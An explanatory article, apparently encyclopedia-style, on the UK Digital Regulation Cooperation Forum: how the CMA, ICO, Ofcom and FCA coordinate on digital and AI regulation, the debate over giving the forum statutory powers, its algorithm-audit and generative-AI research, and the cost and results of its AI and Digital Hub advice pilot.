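# The UK Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum and its work on AI

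## How the forum coordinates four regulators, and the dispute over giving it powers

The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) is a standing arrangement through which four British regulators coordinate their work on digital services and artificial intelligence. Its members are the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the communications regulator Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Parliament has given each regulator powers to investigate and penalise companies, but the forum has no such powers and cannot make rules, take enforcement decisions or tell a member what to do. Peers, ministers, academics and the regulators themselves have argued since 2021 over whether this lack of powers is a strength or a defect.

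### Why one service can fall under four regulators

The members divide the digital economy by sector and by type of harm, so a single product can concern all of them. Rijo (2026), in *DRCF*, a guide for the advertising trade, illustrates this with a consent screen, the box that asks a visitor to accept tracking. If a large social media service shows one, the ICO has an interest because it enforces the UK General Data Protection Regulation, the main law on personal data, along with separate rules on cookies. The CMA also has an interest if the design steers people towards sharing data with the platform and away from its rivals, because it enforces competition and consumer law. Since January 2025, the CMA has also run a special regime for the most powerful digital firms.

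The data may then be used to target advertisements, some of which may be scams. That brings in Ofcom, which regulates broadcasting and telecoms and enforces the Online Safety Act 2023 against search engines and services where users share content. If an advertisement promotes an unregulated investment, that also involves the FCA, which supervises payments, lending and investment products.

The four regulators will often want compatible things from such a service, but not always. In evidence printed in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Digital regulation* (2021), legal scholars at the London School of Economics gave the example of strong encryption, which protects users' privacy but which a regulator concerned with children's safety may want less of.

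AI widens the overlap between regulators because the UK has no dedicated AI regulator, so existing bodies apply the law they already enforce. A bank that uses a model to decide who gets a loan answers to the FCA for how it treats customers and to the ICO for how it uses their data. Tabitha Goldstaub, then chair of the government's advisory AI Council, described this to the Lords committee as the sectoral approach. Goldstaub worried that each regulator had "gone very narrow" on problems that cross sectors, such as bias and loss of privacy. In a Lords debate reported in Hansard's *Digital Regulation* (2022), one speaker objected that equality and data protection law do not cover every issue AI raises, particularly on accountability and explainability.

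The UK appears to have no general AI statute as of December 2026. In March, a legal commentary on Mondaq cited a Financial Times report that an AI Bill was unlikely to feature in May's King's Speech, where the government lists its planned laws. In the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published on 30 October, the four regulators set out how existing frameworks apply to AI products that act on a consumer's behalf.

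### Origins and machinery

The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom launched the forum on 1 July 2020. They already cooperated in pairs and through other networks, but according to their launch document, the DRCF's *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*, online platforms called for more. New responsibilities were also on the way for all three. The government was minded to make Ofcom the regulator of online harms, the ICO had a code on the design of services for children before Parliament, and the CMA was leading a taskforce on competition in digital markets. The FCA took part as an observer at first and became a full member on 1 April 2021. (The ICO has since become the Information Commission, on 30 September 2026. Its functions did not change and the old initials remain in use.)

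Under its published terms of reference, the forum can do little without the consent of every member. The chief executives of the four regulators meet quarterly and decide unanimously on strategy, policy and the programme of work. Even a unanimous decision cannot compel a member or override an individual regulator's decisions. Admitting a fifth member or closing the forum also requires unanimity. A member can leave just by giving notice, which runs for three months or to the end of the current year's programme, whichever is longer.

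One of the four regulators' chief executives chairs the forum, elected by the others for a year. Sarah Cardell of the CMA signed the 2025/26 workplan as chair and still held the post in May 2026, so a chair can apparently serve longer than a year. The forum also has its own chief executive, who is chosen unanimously for an initial two years and is accountable to the heads of the four regulators. Kate Jones holds that post.

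The four regulators share the forum's costs equally. Its central team had six full-time roles in October 2021. By May 2026 it had around 20 full-time staff, according to *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum* (Howes and Gill, 2026), an explainer from the Institute for Government, a think tank. The forum is not incorporated, so its staff are seconded from the regulators or work under arrangements with Ofcom. Most of the expertise comes from specialists at two, three or all four regulators, who form a team for each project with support from the central staff.

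If a team has a policy disagreement, the senior officials who sponsor the project try to settle it. The next level up is the directors, whose listed duties include resolving differences of opinion, followed by the chief executives, who must decide unanimously. The terms of reference set out no further step if the chief executives disagree.

Each autumn the forum issues a call for input, asking businesses, civil society and academics where the regimes overlap or conflict. The chief executives then agree a workplan, due by the end of April, and are supposed to publish a report on the previous year alongside it. They published both the sixth workplan and the 2025/26 report on 27 April 2026, but were late with the 2024/25 report, which the DRCF's *Annual Reports* page dates to 7 July 2025. The delay matters a little more than it would for an ordinary public body, because the workplan and the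 report are the main documents outsiders can use to hold the forum to account. For 2026/27 the DRCF (2026) promised research into consumer attitudes to AI risks, a review of the regulatory measures for managing those risks, and a "Research Lab" to coordinate the members' research agendas.

### The joint statement of May 2021

An early result of this coordination was a joint statement on competition and data protection, which the CMA and the ICO published on 19 May 2021. In a joint statement, two or more members explain how their separate laws apply to the same matter. The two regulators wrote that "rather than competition and data protection being in opposition, they are complementary agendas". Many people had assumed that the two conflict, since privacy law tends to restrict the flow of personal data between companies, while a competition authority may want data to flow so that smaller firms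 can challenge larger ones. Will Hayter of the CMA told the Lords committee later that year that the two are complementary because good data protection and strong competition both depend on users who understand their choices and have control over them.

The statement named two ongoing cases in online advertising, including Google's Privacy Sandbox. Third-party cookies are small files that let advertisers follow people from site to site, and Google planned to replace them in its Chrome browser with its own tools. The change might have improved privacy while leaving rival advertising firms more dependent on Google. The CMA investigated, with the ICO involved on privacy, and accepted formal commitments from Google in February 2022.

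This is probably the best early evidence that the arrangement can work, because the two regulators together applied a position published before a real decision. But the decision was the CMA's alone, under competition law, and the two had already found an interpretation under which their aims were compatible. The case is therefore little evidence of how the arrangement would work in a dispute where they could not reconcile their aims.

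### The proposal for a Digital Regulation Board

In March 2019, before the forum existed, the Lords committee proposed a Digital Authority above the regulators. It would look for gaps in regulation, keep a pool of expert investigators and instruct regulators to deal with particular problems. In 2021 the committee called the forum, which had since been set up, "a small step in the right direction".

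The forum had already told the committee that it saw no need for a larger body. In its written evidence of October 2021, *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*, the members argued that a new authority would compete with them for scarce technical staff, and that they would have to coordinate with it as well as with one another. They also doubted that anyone could separate "digital" matters from the rest of regulation. The FCA, for example, has to treat online and high-street lenders consistently.

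The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee was not persuaded, and its main concern was conflict between the forum's members. Elena Abrusci, an academic witness, argued that the forum had no procedure for trading off contrasting interests and that power might be unbalanced between the regulators. Match Group, which owns dating apps, suggested that companies might sidestep a single regulator, and the committee saw a risk that firms would play regulators off against each other.

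The committee was also concerned about accountability. Stephen Almond of the ICO told its members, "There is no process whereby we can overrule one regulator within the grouping." Each regulator answers to Parliament for its own part in a joint decision, but nobody is accountable for how the group reached it. Andrew Murray of the London School of Economics complained that the forum's plans covered children's rights, yet the Children's Commissioner, who has a statutory duty to represent them, had no seat.

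In its report of 13 December 2021, the committee recommended turning the forum into a statutory Digital Regulation Board that could resolve conflicts by directing its members. An independent chair would settle disputes and answer to Parliament. The regulators would have legal duties to consult and cooperate, and could share their powers. More regulators would join, and a joint committee of both Houses would scrutinise digital regulation as a whole. The committee did not want to merge the regulators, and warned against letting any one of them become unmanageable.

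The government refused on 28 March 2022. In the reply quoted by the House of Lords Library, ministers said a board with powers of direction might "confuse issues of regulator independence and accountability" and would be left to make trade-offs that belong to the government and the legislature. Lord Parkinson, the minister who defended the refusal in the Lords that July, put more weight on speed. He argued, according to Hansard, that statutory bodies are slow to create and cumbersome to run, while remits were changing quickly and companies wanted more clarity about who was responsible for what. He also argued that a forum with more members would find it harder to finish particular projects quickly.

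The constitutional part of this reply is the stronger one. If a board ordered the ICO to give way to the CMA, it would in effect be ranking two Acts of Parliament, and a company that wanted to challenge the outcome might struggle to work out whose decision it was. But the government's alternative leaves any conflict that only legislation can settle with the disagreeing regulators until the law changes. Almond had pointed out to the same committee that changing the law takes years, while a firm can launch a new product in weeks or months.

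### What the regulators asked for, and what followed

The forum's members opposed a new authority, but they did not claim that goodwill was enough. In a paper submitted to the government on 4 May 2021, the DRCF's *Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum*, the CMA, the ICO and Ofcom acknowledged the limits of a voluntary approach and proposed changes to the law. (The FCA had only just joined, and the paper does not speak for it.)

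Their most concrete complaint was about sharing confidential information. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the CMA and Ofcom could give each other information about a business if it helped the recipient carry out its own functions. The Act's list of qualifying functions omitted the ICO's work under data protection law, so this permission did not cover sharing to support that work. More generally, the law allowed sharing to help a single regulator do its own job but did not provide for joint work. A memorandum of understanding between regulators could not solve this because it does not change the law.

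The three regulators also suggested new duties. As a precedent, they cited the law requiring the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, to coordinate where their functions overlap. Ministers took up some of these ideas, mostly one regulatory regime at a time.

| Proposal of May 2021 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Wider legal routes for sharing information | In July 2022 the minister announced a change to the Communications Act 2003 to let Ofcom disclose information to other regulators for its online safety work |
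| Duties to consult one another | Parliament placed one on the CMA in 2024; a 2022 data protection Bill proposed another for the ICO |
| A general duty to cooperate | Absent from the measures the minister listed in July 2022 |
| A shared secondary duty, such as promoting the interests of consumers and citizens | Also absent from that list |
| A way for government to state its priorities | The Secretary of State wrote to the forum with priorities in March 2022 |

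Section 107 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 sets out the CMA's duty to consult other regulators when it proposes to use its powers over the largest digital firms. The CMA must consult the FCA or Ofcom if it considers that they may have overlapping functions in the matter. It must consult the ICO if it considers that its action is likely to have a material adverse effect on the ICO's ability to do its job.

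In each case the CMA decides whether the condition holds. It can also skip the consultation if it considers that the burden outweighs the benefit. The section does not require it to reach agreement with the regulator it has consulted. The section gives cooperation a legal basis, but it falls well short of the power of direction that the Lords committee wanted.

### Outside assessments and forums abroad

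The fullest legal critique comes from Aysem Diker Vanberg of Goldsmiths, University of London. In *Coordinating digital regulation in the UK*, Diker Vanberg (2023) asks whether the forum is "up to the task" and concludes, roughly, that it is not as it stands. The paper is based on a close reading of legislation, official papers and evidence given to the Lords committee, so many of its criticisms are the committee's own, including that the forum has no power to direct, only four members, no independent chair and weak accountability. Diker Vanberg rejects the government's argument about independence and argues that an overarching authority could have been more independent and accountable than the existing regulators.

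Diker Vanberg also goes further than the committee, proposing that the forum consult all the regulators concerned, choose a remedy and enforce it against the company, or at least mediate between members. The article makes a fair argument about risk, but it does not establish that deadlock has been a problem in practice. It gives a hypothetical example of the ICO refusing to share information with the CMA in a live case, but documents no such refusal, and it presents the actual case it discusses, Privacy Sandbox, as an example of successful cooperation.

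Martin Kretschmer and Philip Schlesinger, of the CREATe research centre at the University of Glasgow, are studying the forum in a project that runs from 2023 to 2028. The project produced a research note in 2025 and an article in the journal *Policy & Internet* in 2026, based on in-depth interviews and exchanges with the forum's staff. *Researching the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF)*, in which they summarise the article, describes the forum as the "collective agent" of its four members. It concludes that the forum has shown that statutory agencies can cross boundaries and pool what they know.

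Fieldwork inside regulators is rare, and theirs reveals working habits that published documents don't show. It also relies on trust built over years with the organisations studied, and insiders are better placed to report that cooperation has improved than whether companies or consumers have noticed. The Institute for Government explainer is a reference guide, most useful for details of the forum's size and staffing.

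Other countries have set up forums of their own. Australia and the Netherlands had them by 2022, and Schlesinger and Kretschmer also list Canada and Ireland. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Canadian Digital Regulators Forum*, the Canadian forum dates from June 2023 and brings together the regulators for broadcasting and telecoms, competition, privacy and copyright, under a chair that rotates every year. In the same month the DRCF launched an international network to link such bodies. Lord Parkinson had already cited the foreign interest as a sign that the flexible model works. It is weaker support than he suggested, because it shows only that overlapping remits are a common problem and that a forum is easy to copy.

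The forum's work on AI provides better evidence. This work includes its papers on algorithms from 2022, the advice service it piloted in 2024 and 2025, and its response to personal AI agents in 2026. The dispute over powers raises three questions about each: whether the forum produces one position where the laws overlap, whether that position reaches firms in time to affect what they build, and what happens when the members disagree.

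## Research on algorithm audits and generative AI

The forum's first substantial work on AI was a pair of discussion papers about algorithms, which it released on 28 April 2022. Both open with a note that they do not indicate any member's current or future policy. Much of the forum's later research carries a similar disclaimer, so any effect on firms depends on what each regulator does with its own guidance and powers.

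### Six shared concerns

The DRCF's *The benefits and harms of algorithms* (2022) lists six areas that concern all four regulators: transparency, fairness, access to information and services, the resilience of systems to failure and attack, people's ability to make informed decisions, and healthy competition. It uses "algorithms" to mean any automated processing of data, from simple statistics to machine learning.

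Many of the harms the regulators described were accidental. In one American case, a system that referred patients to specialist healthcare programmes used each patient's yearly costs as a measure of risk. Black patients had lower costs on average than white patients with the same chronic conditions, so they were less likely to be referred. The regulators also warned that human review is not a foolproof safeguard, and that organisations often know little about the algorithms they buy.

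The regulators' treatment of fairness shows the limits of their agreement. Data protection law requires organisations to process personal data fairly, the Equality Act prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race, and consumer law has its own fairness test for contract terms. The regulators listed these rules together but did not explain what a firm should do if its system passed one test and failed another. At this stage, the project probably helped the regulators more than firms. They wrote that it had improved their understanding of one another's powers and of tensions between protecting privacy and promoting competition.

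### How the three kinds of audit work

The DRCF's companion paper, *Auditing algorithms* (2022), uses "audit" to mean any assessment of an algorithmic system, whether by its owner, a regulator or an outsider. It distinguishes governance, empirical and technical audits.

A governance audit of a bank's lending model covers the policies and records around the model. The auditor would ask which senior manager is responsible for the model, whether the bank assessed the risks to applicants' personal data, and how often loan officers overrule the model's recommendation. The auditor needs documents and interviews, but not the code. A bank with its paperwork in order could pass even if the model rejected too many good borrowers from one group.

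An empirical audit compares a model's inputs with its outputs. If a bank cooperates, an auditor could submit pairs of test loan applications that differ only in one detail, such as the postcode. The auditor could also check the model's predictions against who later repaid, although nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Outsiders without access sometimes pose as customers, but researchers told the forum that the law on creating fake users was unclear. An empirical audit can show that applicants from one area do worse, but generally not why.

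For that, the bank would need a technical audit, in which specialists inspect the model's training data, its code and the objective used to train it. They might find that postcode was standing in for ethnicity, which the bank had removed from the data. This kind of audit needs the most access and expertise. It can still miss problems that appear only in use, because auditors can rarely reproduce live conditions or predict how people and other algorithms will react to the system.

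All three kinds of audit go out of date quickly. Some firms retrain their models weekly or even daily, and an audit's results may not hold for the retrained model. The regulators therefore suggested that audit certificates might need an expiry date.

Google's Privacy Sandbox, the advertising case the CMA and the ICO worked on together, involved all three types of audit. Google committed to having a trustee check its internal processes and to experiments measuring effects such as changes in publishers' revenue. It also ran functional tests on each tool.

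Even a thorough audit resolves little without an agreed standard for judging the results. ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported racial bias in COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The tool's developer used a different definition of fairness and denied that the tool had harmful bias. Many statistical definitions of fairness are mutually exclusive, so an auditor has to choose between them before deciding that a tool has failed.

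The scope of an audit limits what it can find. HireVue, a recruitment company, hired an outside auditor to review its candidate assessments and then said that the audit had found no bias. HireVue and the auditor had reportedly agreed to examine only one specific use, which excluded the facial analysis that had made the product controversial.

### The audit market and six possible roles for regulators

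The forum interviewed 14 experts and held two workshops on the state of auditing. Participants said that anyone could enter the market without proof of quality, and that standards were too vague to test a system against. Academics and charities struggled to access systems, and some feared legal action for collecting data from websites. People harmed by an algorithm had no clear way to seek redress. Some participants doubted that auditors would look hard for faults in companies that paid them, and compared this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis.

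The regulators turned these problems into six hypotheses about what "some regulators" might do, and invited comments. They did not expect to take one approach across all four regimes. The DRCF (2022) published a summary of the 31 responses on 23 September 2022. (The forum's list of papers dates it to 23 October 2023, apparently because of a later upload.)

| Possible role for regulators | Response | Main reservation |
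|---|---|---|
| Clarify how an outside audit can help to show compliance | General support | An audit covers one use of a system at one moment |
| Issue guidance on how outsiders should conduct audits | General support | Guidance takes a lot of work to write and update |
| Help standards bodies turn legal requirements into tests | General support | Firms could game the tests, for instance through their choice of data |
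| Create a secure channel for sharing audit findings with regulators | Many opposed | Data breaches and loss of commercial secrets |
| Accredit auditors | Generally positive | Cost to regulators and burdens on audit firms |
| Expand sandboxes, where firms test systems under supervision | Positive | Of limited use to small firms unless cheap and simple |

According to the DRCF, 26% of the responses came from private firms, 16% from individuals, and the rest from other organisations, including civil society groups. Respondents that agreed to be named included Meta, Microsoft, Deloitte, the consumer group Which? and the Trades Union Congress. Some respondents disputed the suggestion that social media algorithms drive political polarisation, while others wanted more on workers and the environment. The summary does not link views to named respondents, so readers cannot tell how much of the support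 for accreditation came from firms that would sell audits.

Respondents repeatedly asked for help in understanding what the different regimes require. More than one proposed joint guidance or position statements, especially where the regimes seemed to conflict. Critics of the forum thought it would struggle to produce a single position of this kind.

### From auditing to AI assurance

The forum continued this work with internal workshops on audit methods and a project on how organisations buy algorithms. It increasingly used the word "assurance", which covers any method of measuring and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy. The DRCF's *Building capabilities to assess algorithmic systems* (2023) explained that members might rely on outside auditors in their own investigations, or to check that a firm had kept its promises. The members had also been hiring, and Ofcom alone had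 close to 50 specialists in data science and machine learning.

The forum then interviewed assurance providers for *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024). Two years after the first paper, the providers still had no agreed definition of their service, and most wanted universally accepted technical standards. They were preparing to check clients against foreign rules such as the EU AI Act, but said they needed to do more work before they could offer checks against British regimes such as Ofcom's online safety rules or the CMA's powers over large digital firms. Many said clients sought assurance mainly to protect their reputation, though foreign regulation was becoming a more important reason.

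The forum came closest to answering the earlier request for clarity in the DRCF's *AI Assurance* (2025), published in January 2025. Each regulator explained where an outside assessment might be useful under its own law:

- Ofcom's guidance recommends that online services consider outside assessments when they judge the risk of illegal content.
- The ICO looks for evidence of external audit or accreditation when it carries out its own audits, and has sometimes asked for an independent audit during an investigation.
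- The CMA advised anyone who designs or carries out assurance to take account of consumer law, which applies even if a firm bought its AI system from someone else.
- The FCA left the choice of method to firms but held them responsible for the outcome.

This is useful to a compliance officer, but the document gives four separate answers. The bank in the example above would learn that both the FCA and the ICO might welcome an audit of its lending model, but not whether one audit could satisfy both. The Ofcom and ICO expectations do affect firms, but they come from those regulators' own guidance and audit practice, and the article added none.

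As of December 2026, the four regulators appear to have no common audit standard, and UK law appears to impose no general duty to have an algorithm audited. Firms can follow voluntary international standards, and a regulator can demand an assessment in a particular case. The FCA, for example, can make a firm pay for a report by an approved expert.

Experience abroad suggests that requiring audits would not be enough by itself. The EU requires very large online platforms to undergo regular independent audits, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code and conduct* (2024). New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but the institute could identify only around 20 employers there that had completed and published one. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann argue in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) that the methods and culture of traditional audit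 firms could weaken important parts of both the EU's platform law and Britain's Online Safety Act.

### What consumers and firms told the forum about generative AI

The forum's research on generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request, began with a qualitative study of consumers that Thinks Insight & Strategy, a research consultancy, ran for the FCA and the CMA. According to the DRCF's *New report on consumer use and understanding of generative AI* (2024), few people understood the technology deeply, and people tended to rely on shortcuts to decide how far to trust it. In *UK consumers' openness to AI financial advice could breed 'over-confidence,' research suggests*, Hersey (2024) warned that people might trust AI financial advice because they assumed it was regulated.

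The consultancy followed this with an online survey of 4,000 people in January 2025, using quotas and weights to match the UK population on characteristics such as age, region and ethnicity. The results appear in the DRCF's *Understanding Consumer Use of Generative AI* (2025). Of those surveyed, 92% had heard of generative AI and 35% had knowingly used it. Another 40% had used it without realising, mostly by reading AI summaries in search results. A third of all respondents believed that the UK had no regulation of generative AI, and few expected compensation if an error cost them money.

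About a third of users had noticed problems such as missing or inaccurate information. One in ten of those reported harm as a result, including fraud and mistakes at work, which implies roughly 3% of users. The true rate could be higher, because people who don't know they are using AI are unlikely to report harm from it. The survey also left out people who are not online, and its findings may be out of date because AI has changed since January 2025. In more recent research by the FCA, 13% of consumers were willing to give AI real-time access to their banking and financial data, which involves far more than reading search summaries.

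For the DRCF's *What the UK Told Us About AI Adoption and Digital Regulation* (2026), Stergios Aidinlis, a research fellow in its central team, drew on a survey of UK firms and interviews with senior people in companies, government and regulators. About 29% of respondents named technical skills as a main hurdle. About 53% told users when they were dealing with AI, what its limits were and how to report problems. Small and medium firms mostly bought generative AI instead of building it, often with little long-term support, and could bear risks that larger buyers negotiate away.

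The article does not give the number of firms surveyed or interviews held, which makes its percentages hard to use. It reports that 88% of firms follow formal standards such as ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. That seems high for British business as a whole, and may reflect which firms took part. *AI Adoption Research*, from the government's technology department (DSIT), is better documented, with 3,500 telephone interviews between February and May 2025. Technopolis Group, which worked on that study, lists a lack of identified need and limited AI skills as the top barriers to adoption, and says firms also frequently cited unclear regulation.

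Aidinlis's interviews are more informative than the percentages. Compliance staff wanted worked examples and templates showing how the rules apply when they buy or deploy a system, not more rules. Respondents had asked the forum for much the same in 2022. Since then, the forum had piloted an advice service for individual firms and was planning a digital library of the four regulators' rules.

### The 2026 consumer project and the Research Lab

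On 3 June 2026 the forum opened a new project with a call for evidence, *Consumer interest and AI* (2026). In the first part, which had a deadline of 3 July, the forum asked which risks, including an AI agent making a purchase without authorisation, people would accept in return for the benefits of AI. It also asked whether regulators should impose strict liability, which would make a company responsible for harm even if it had not been careless. In the second part, which closed on 2 September, it asked what regulators, firms and consumers could do about the risks.

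The forum said it did not plan to issue advice or guidance in reply, but that the responses might inform events such as its 2027 Responsible AI Forum. It appears to have published no findings by early December 2026. It also appears to have published no details of the Research Lab promised in its 2026/27 workplan, so it is too early to judge whether the Lab will do more than coordinate studies the members would have carried out anyway.

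### How the regulators use AI themselves

The forum's research is more closely connected to enforcement where the regulators use AI in their own work. The DRCF (2026) described this on 24 June, after six sessions over twelve months in which members compared their tools and methods. One subject was website design that pushes people into poor choices. The CMA and the ICO published a joint paper on this in 2023, and the ICO has since secured wider compliance with the rules on non-essential cookies. It is unclear how much the paper contributed, because the ICO was enforcing existing rules.

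The CMA has gone furthest, building an AI agent that goes through online purchases as a customer would and records what happens. The agent is meant to find practices such as drip pricing, where a seller adds compulsory fees late in the checkout. This is in effect an empirical audit on a much larger scale than human testers could manage. The CMA says the investment enabled it to open investigations into eight businesses and send advisory letters to a hundred more. This changed enforcement practice, but the change came from the CMA's own tool and powers. The forum gave the other regulators a chance to learn from it.

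The FCA's results were more mixed. It ran a short pilot in which language models simulated different kinds of consumer and looked for "sludge", meaning obstacles such as a difficult process for cancelling a subscription. The models completed many checks quickly, but they sometimes misread web pages and needed careful instructions to give consistent results. The FCA concluded that people still had to review the findings.

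Several of the regulators have also built tests for their own AI tools. They ask the model a set of questions, compare its responses with reference answers, and pass or fail it on criteria such as accuracy. Writing the questions and reference answers takes a long time, and the method works best for tasks whose requirements are easy to specify.

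## The AI and Digital Hub: what the pilot delivered and what replaced it

The AI and Digital Hub was a year-long pilot that opened on 22 April 2024. It offered individual firms free help with overlapping regulatory regimes, which respondents to the forum's algorithm papers had requested. A firm with a new product could submit its questions to the regulators through a single form and receive a single reply.

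### The research behind the design

The forum paid for the design work with a grant from the Regulators' Pioneer Fund, a government scheme for experiments in regulation. It hired EY Seren, a design consultancy, which worked with more than 60 innovators over 12 weeks in 2023. According to the DRCF's *Multi-agency Advice Service Final Recommendations Report* (2023), firms whose products crossed regulatory boundaries had to repeat the same conversations with several regulators and "play diplomat" between them. Start-ups often did not know which regulator to approach or how to interpret the guidance they found.

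The consultancy and the firms came up with 13 ideas, including a kitemark for compliant businesses and a directory of certified consultants. The regulators chose a support service for individual firms and an archive of case studies. They worried that the support service would attract more enquiries than they could handle, so they decided to screen every application.

The evidence of demand was thin. The consultancy EY Seren circulated a trial application form for five days. Nine people completed it, and another 16 started but gave up. The regulators judged most of the nine enquiries relevant, and EY Seren recommended a pilot partly to find out how many firms would use the service.

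DSIT's *Regulators' Pioneer Fund (RPF3) Evaluation* (2024) concluded that the project had validated the need for a service. But the project team struggled to find innovative firms to take part, so some firms contributed at more than one stage. The evaluators relied heavily on the project team's own account, and the only beneficiary whose feedback they reported in detail was Ofcom, a member of the forum. They also noted that the project had taught the regulators little about the practicalities of running a service across four organisations. Those practicalities later caused much of the delay.

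### Entry criteria and the path of a query

The DRCF's *AI and Digital Hub* page set four conditions for entry:

- The product, service or business model had to be innovative, meaning that it involved a new or adapted way of doing something.
- It had to be largely digital or use AI.
- It had to benefit consumers, businesses or the UK economy.
- The query had to concern a difficulty that fell within the remits of at least two of the four regulators.

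In *Preparing for launch* (2024), the DRCF promised to interpret "innovative" broadly enough to include small improvements. The last condition mattered more, because it kept the Hub from duplicating the help each regulator already gave firms on its own rules.

An applicant described its product and its query on an online form. A group of policy and legal specialists from the four regulators checked the application against the criteria, and one regulator took the lead on the reply. The group then talked to the applicant to help it refine its questions, since some applicants understood too little about the regimes to know what to ask.

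Each regulator wrote about its own law, and the group combined the drafts. Every regulator involved then had to approve the text through its own internal procedure. A board of directors from the four regulators and the forum's central team met every fortnight to deal with problems. The forum aimed to answer an eligible query within eight weeks. After answering, it consulted the firm about confidentiality and published an anonymised case study.

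The Hub gave informal advice, which did not bind the regulators or certify that a product was legal. Firms in the 2023 research had wanted reassurance that they would not face penalties if the regulators discovered a compliance problem. The published case studies provide little such reassurance, because the regulators gave their advice "without prejudice to any future regulatory intervention".

### One case: an online forum for people with health conditions

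A start-up asked five questions about a discussion forum where people with particular health conditions could share their experiences. It was considering targeted advertising and AI-generated health suggestions. The ICO, the CMA and Ofcom answered on 19 December 2024 in the DRCF's *AI and Online Forums* (2024), which is more than 40 pages long.

| The firm's question | ICO | CMA | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|---|
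| Do we need consent to share aggregated health information with advertising technology companies? | Yes, explicit consent, which existing cookie banners struggle to obtain | Terms of use must be fair and clear | No advice |
| What are our duties if we target adverts using health information? | Assess the data protection risks first and use as little personal data as possible | Do not mislead users; targeting can sometimes count as an aggressive practice | No advice |
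| How do we keep interactions between users safe? | No advice | Tackle misleading content from businesses that use the forum | Assess the risk of illegal content by mid-March 2025, and whether children are likely to use the service by mid-April |
| What if profiles are public by default? | Children's profiles must be private by default | Terms must be fair, and users must be able to switch to private easily (joint advice with the ICO) | Moderate content, handle complaints and consider age checks |
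| What if AI makes "best suggestions" about health? | Label them as AI-driven and not professional medical advice | Never falsely claim that a product cures illness; disclose the use of AI and its limits | Assess the risk that the system recommends illegal or harmful content |

The regulators' answers overlapped most usefully on personal data. The CMA explained that if the firm hid how it used people's information, it might breach consumer law as well as data protection law. A data protection breach would not automatically prove a consumer law breach, but the CMA would probably take it into account. A firm that had asked only the ICO could easily have missed the consumer law risk.

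The advice recommended making profiles private by default for adults too, which would protect personal data and reduce exposure to harmful content. This is the closest the document comes to a single position across the regimes. A table near the front shows which regulators are responsible for which paragraphs, but it lists none for this recommendation. That may be an oversight, though the regulators accepted responsibility only for the paragraphs listed against their names.

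The advice on AI suggestions was less coordinated. The ICO recommended a label and warned that consumer law would probably add to the ICO's own requirements, while the CMA separately listed what users would need to know. The firm could probably satisfy both regulators with one well-written notice, but it would have to draft that notice itself.

The three regulators could not advise on medical regulation, and told the firm to approach other bodies such as the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which is not a member of the forum. This may have been the most important gap, because the service makes recommendations to people who are ill. Some firms had told EY Seren in 2023 that they would need regulators from outside the forum.

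In this case, the three sets of rules were mostly consistent. In the DRCF's *Advertising Financial Promotions* (2025), another applicant, a firm with an AI tool for checking adverts, asked the FCA and Ofcom directly where their rules diverged and how the tool should handle the discrepancies. The regulators listed areas where their rules intersect and mentioned a joint project that was still exploring how some of them interact. They did not identify a divergence or say how the tool should deal with one, and they stressed that firms were responsible for their own compliance. The reply offered little of the directive advice or examples of good compliance that EY Seren had found innovators wanted.

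### Take-up, speed and cost

The Hub received 30 applications, according to the DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025). Nine organisations received full responses and 11 received partial assistance. The other ten did not meet the criteria or did not proceed for reasons such as lack of contact from the applicant. Most applications came from small or micro businesses and concerned AI. The forum published eight case studies, and the ICO took part in at least six, according to the forum's *Case Studies* page.

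The regulators' fear of too many enquiries proved unfounded. The forum blamed the modest start on the timing of the launch, and acknowledged that few firms had heard of the Hub or the forum. It later hired a marketing agency, 23Red, whose campaign appeared 3.1 million times in LinkedIn feeds and raised web searches for the Hub by 197%. Applications rose noticeably, but still averaged only one every 12 days over the year.

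Accepted applications took between 93 and 169 days, against a target of 56 days (eight weeks). Even the fastest took about two-thirds longer than planned, and the slowest took three times as long. Advice this slow could arrive after the decisions it was meant to inform. *Regulation isn't a roadblock* (Jones, 2025) reports that most of the businesses were still at the idea or early development stage, so the delay may have done less harm than these figures suggest.

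The case studies were also slow to appear. The forum had wanted innovators to look for an existing answer before applying, but it didn't publish the first case study until 10 February 2025, nearly ten months into the pilot.

The Hub cost £1,269,248 in total, made up of £256,009 for set-up between November 2023 and March 2024 and £1,013,239 for delivery over the following year. The Independent's *Pilot scheme to give AI regulation advice to businesses* had put the funding behind the pilot at around £2 million. Dividing the total cost by the 20 organisations helped gives:

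£1,269,248 ÷ 20 = £63,462, or about £63,000 each.

This is a crude measure. The money also paid for set-up, marketing, a better website, the evaluation, and case studies that any firm can read. The regulators also learned how to run such a service. The calculation counts partial answers as full ones. Without the set-up costs, the figure falls to about £51,000.

Staffing accounted for £803,498 of the delivery costs, or about £40,000 for each organisation helped. A larger service would spread some of the delivery costs over more firms, but much of the staffing cost would probably rise with the number of queries, because specialists from at least two regulators had to work on each full answer and those regulators had to approve it.

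### What the evaluation found

The forum commissioned the Centre for Strategy and Evaluation Services (CSES), a consultancy, to assess the pilot using interviews, documents and stakeholder feedback. Firms told CSES that they understood their obligations better, felt more confident about their decisions and had saved time and money. One applicant said that if it hadn't used the Hub, it would have launched in the UK without knowing what rules applied. After receiving advice, another made the UK a priority market and put more resources into expanding there.

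The regulators reported closer working relationships and a better understanding of new technology, particularly in health and finance. They also became more willing to show one another early drafts, which exposed disagreements sooner. They had started with different views on how much risk they could take when giving advice, and found it difficult to agree on wording that spanned more than one regulator's remit. The forum acknowledged that it had "an ambition for fully cohesive responses, yet to be realised".

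Answers were slow partly because some regulators were still writing the relevant guidance. In the health case, Ofcom had published its main statement on illegal content only three days before the advice went out, and its guidance on protecting children was still in draft. Meetings with firms were also hard to schedule, many questions needed work before anyone could answer them, and the regulators had different procedures for approving the final text.

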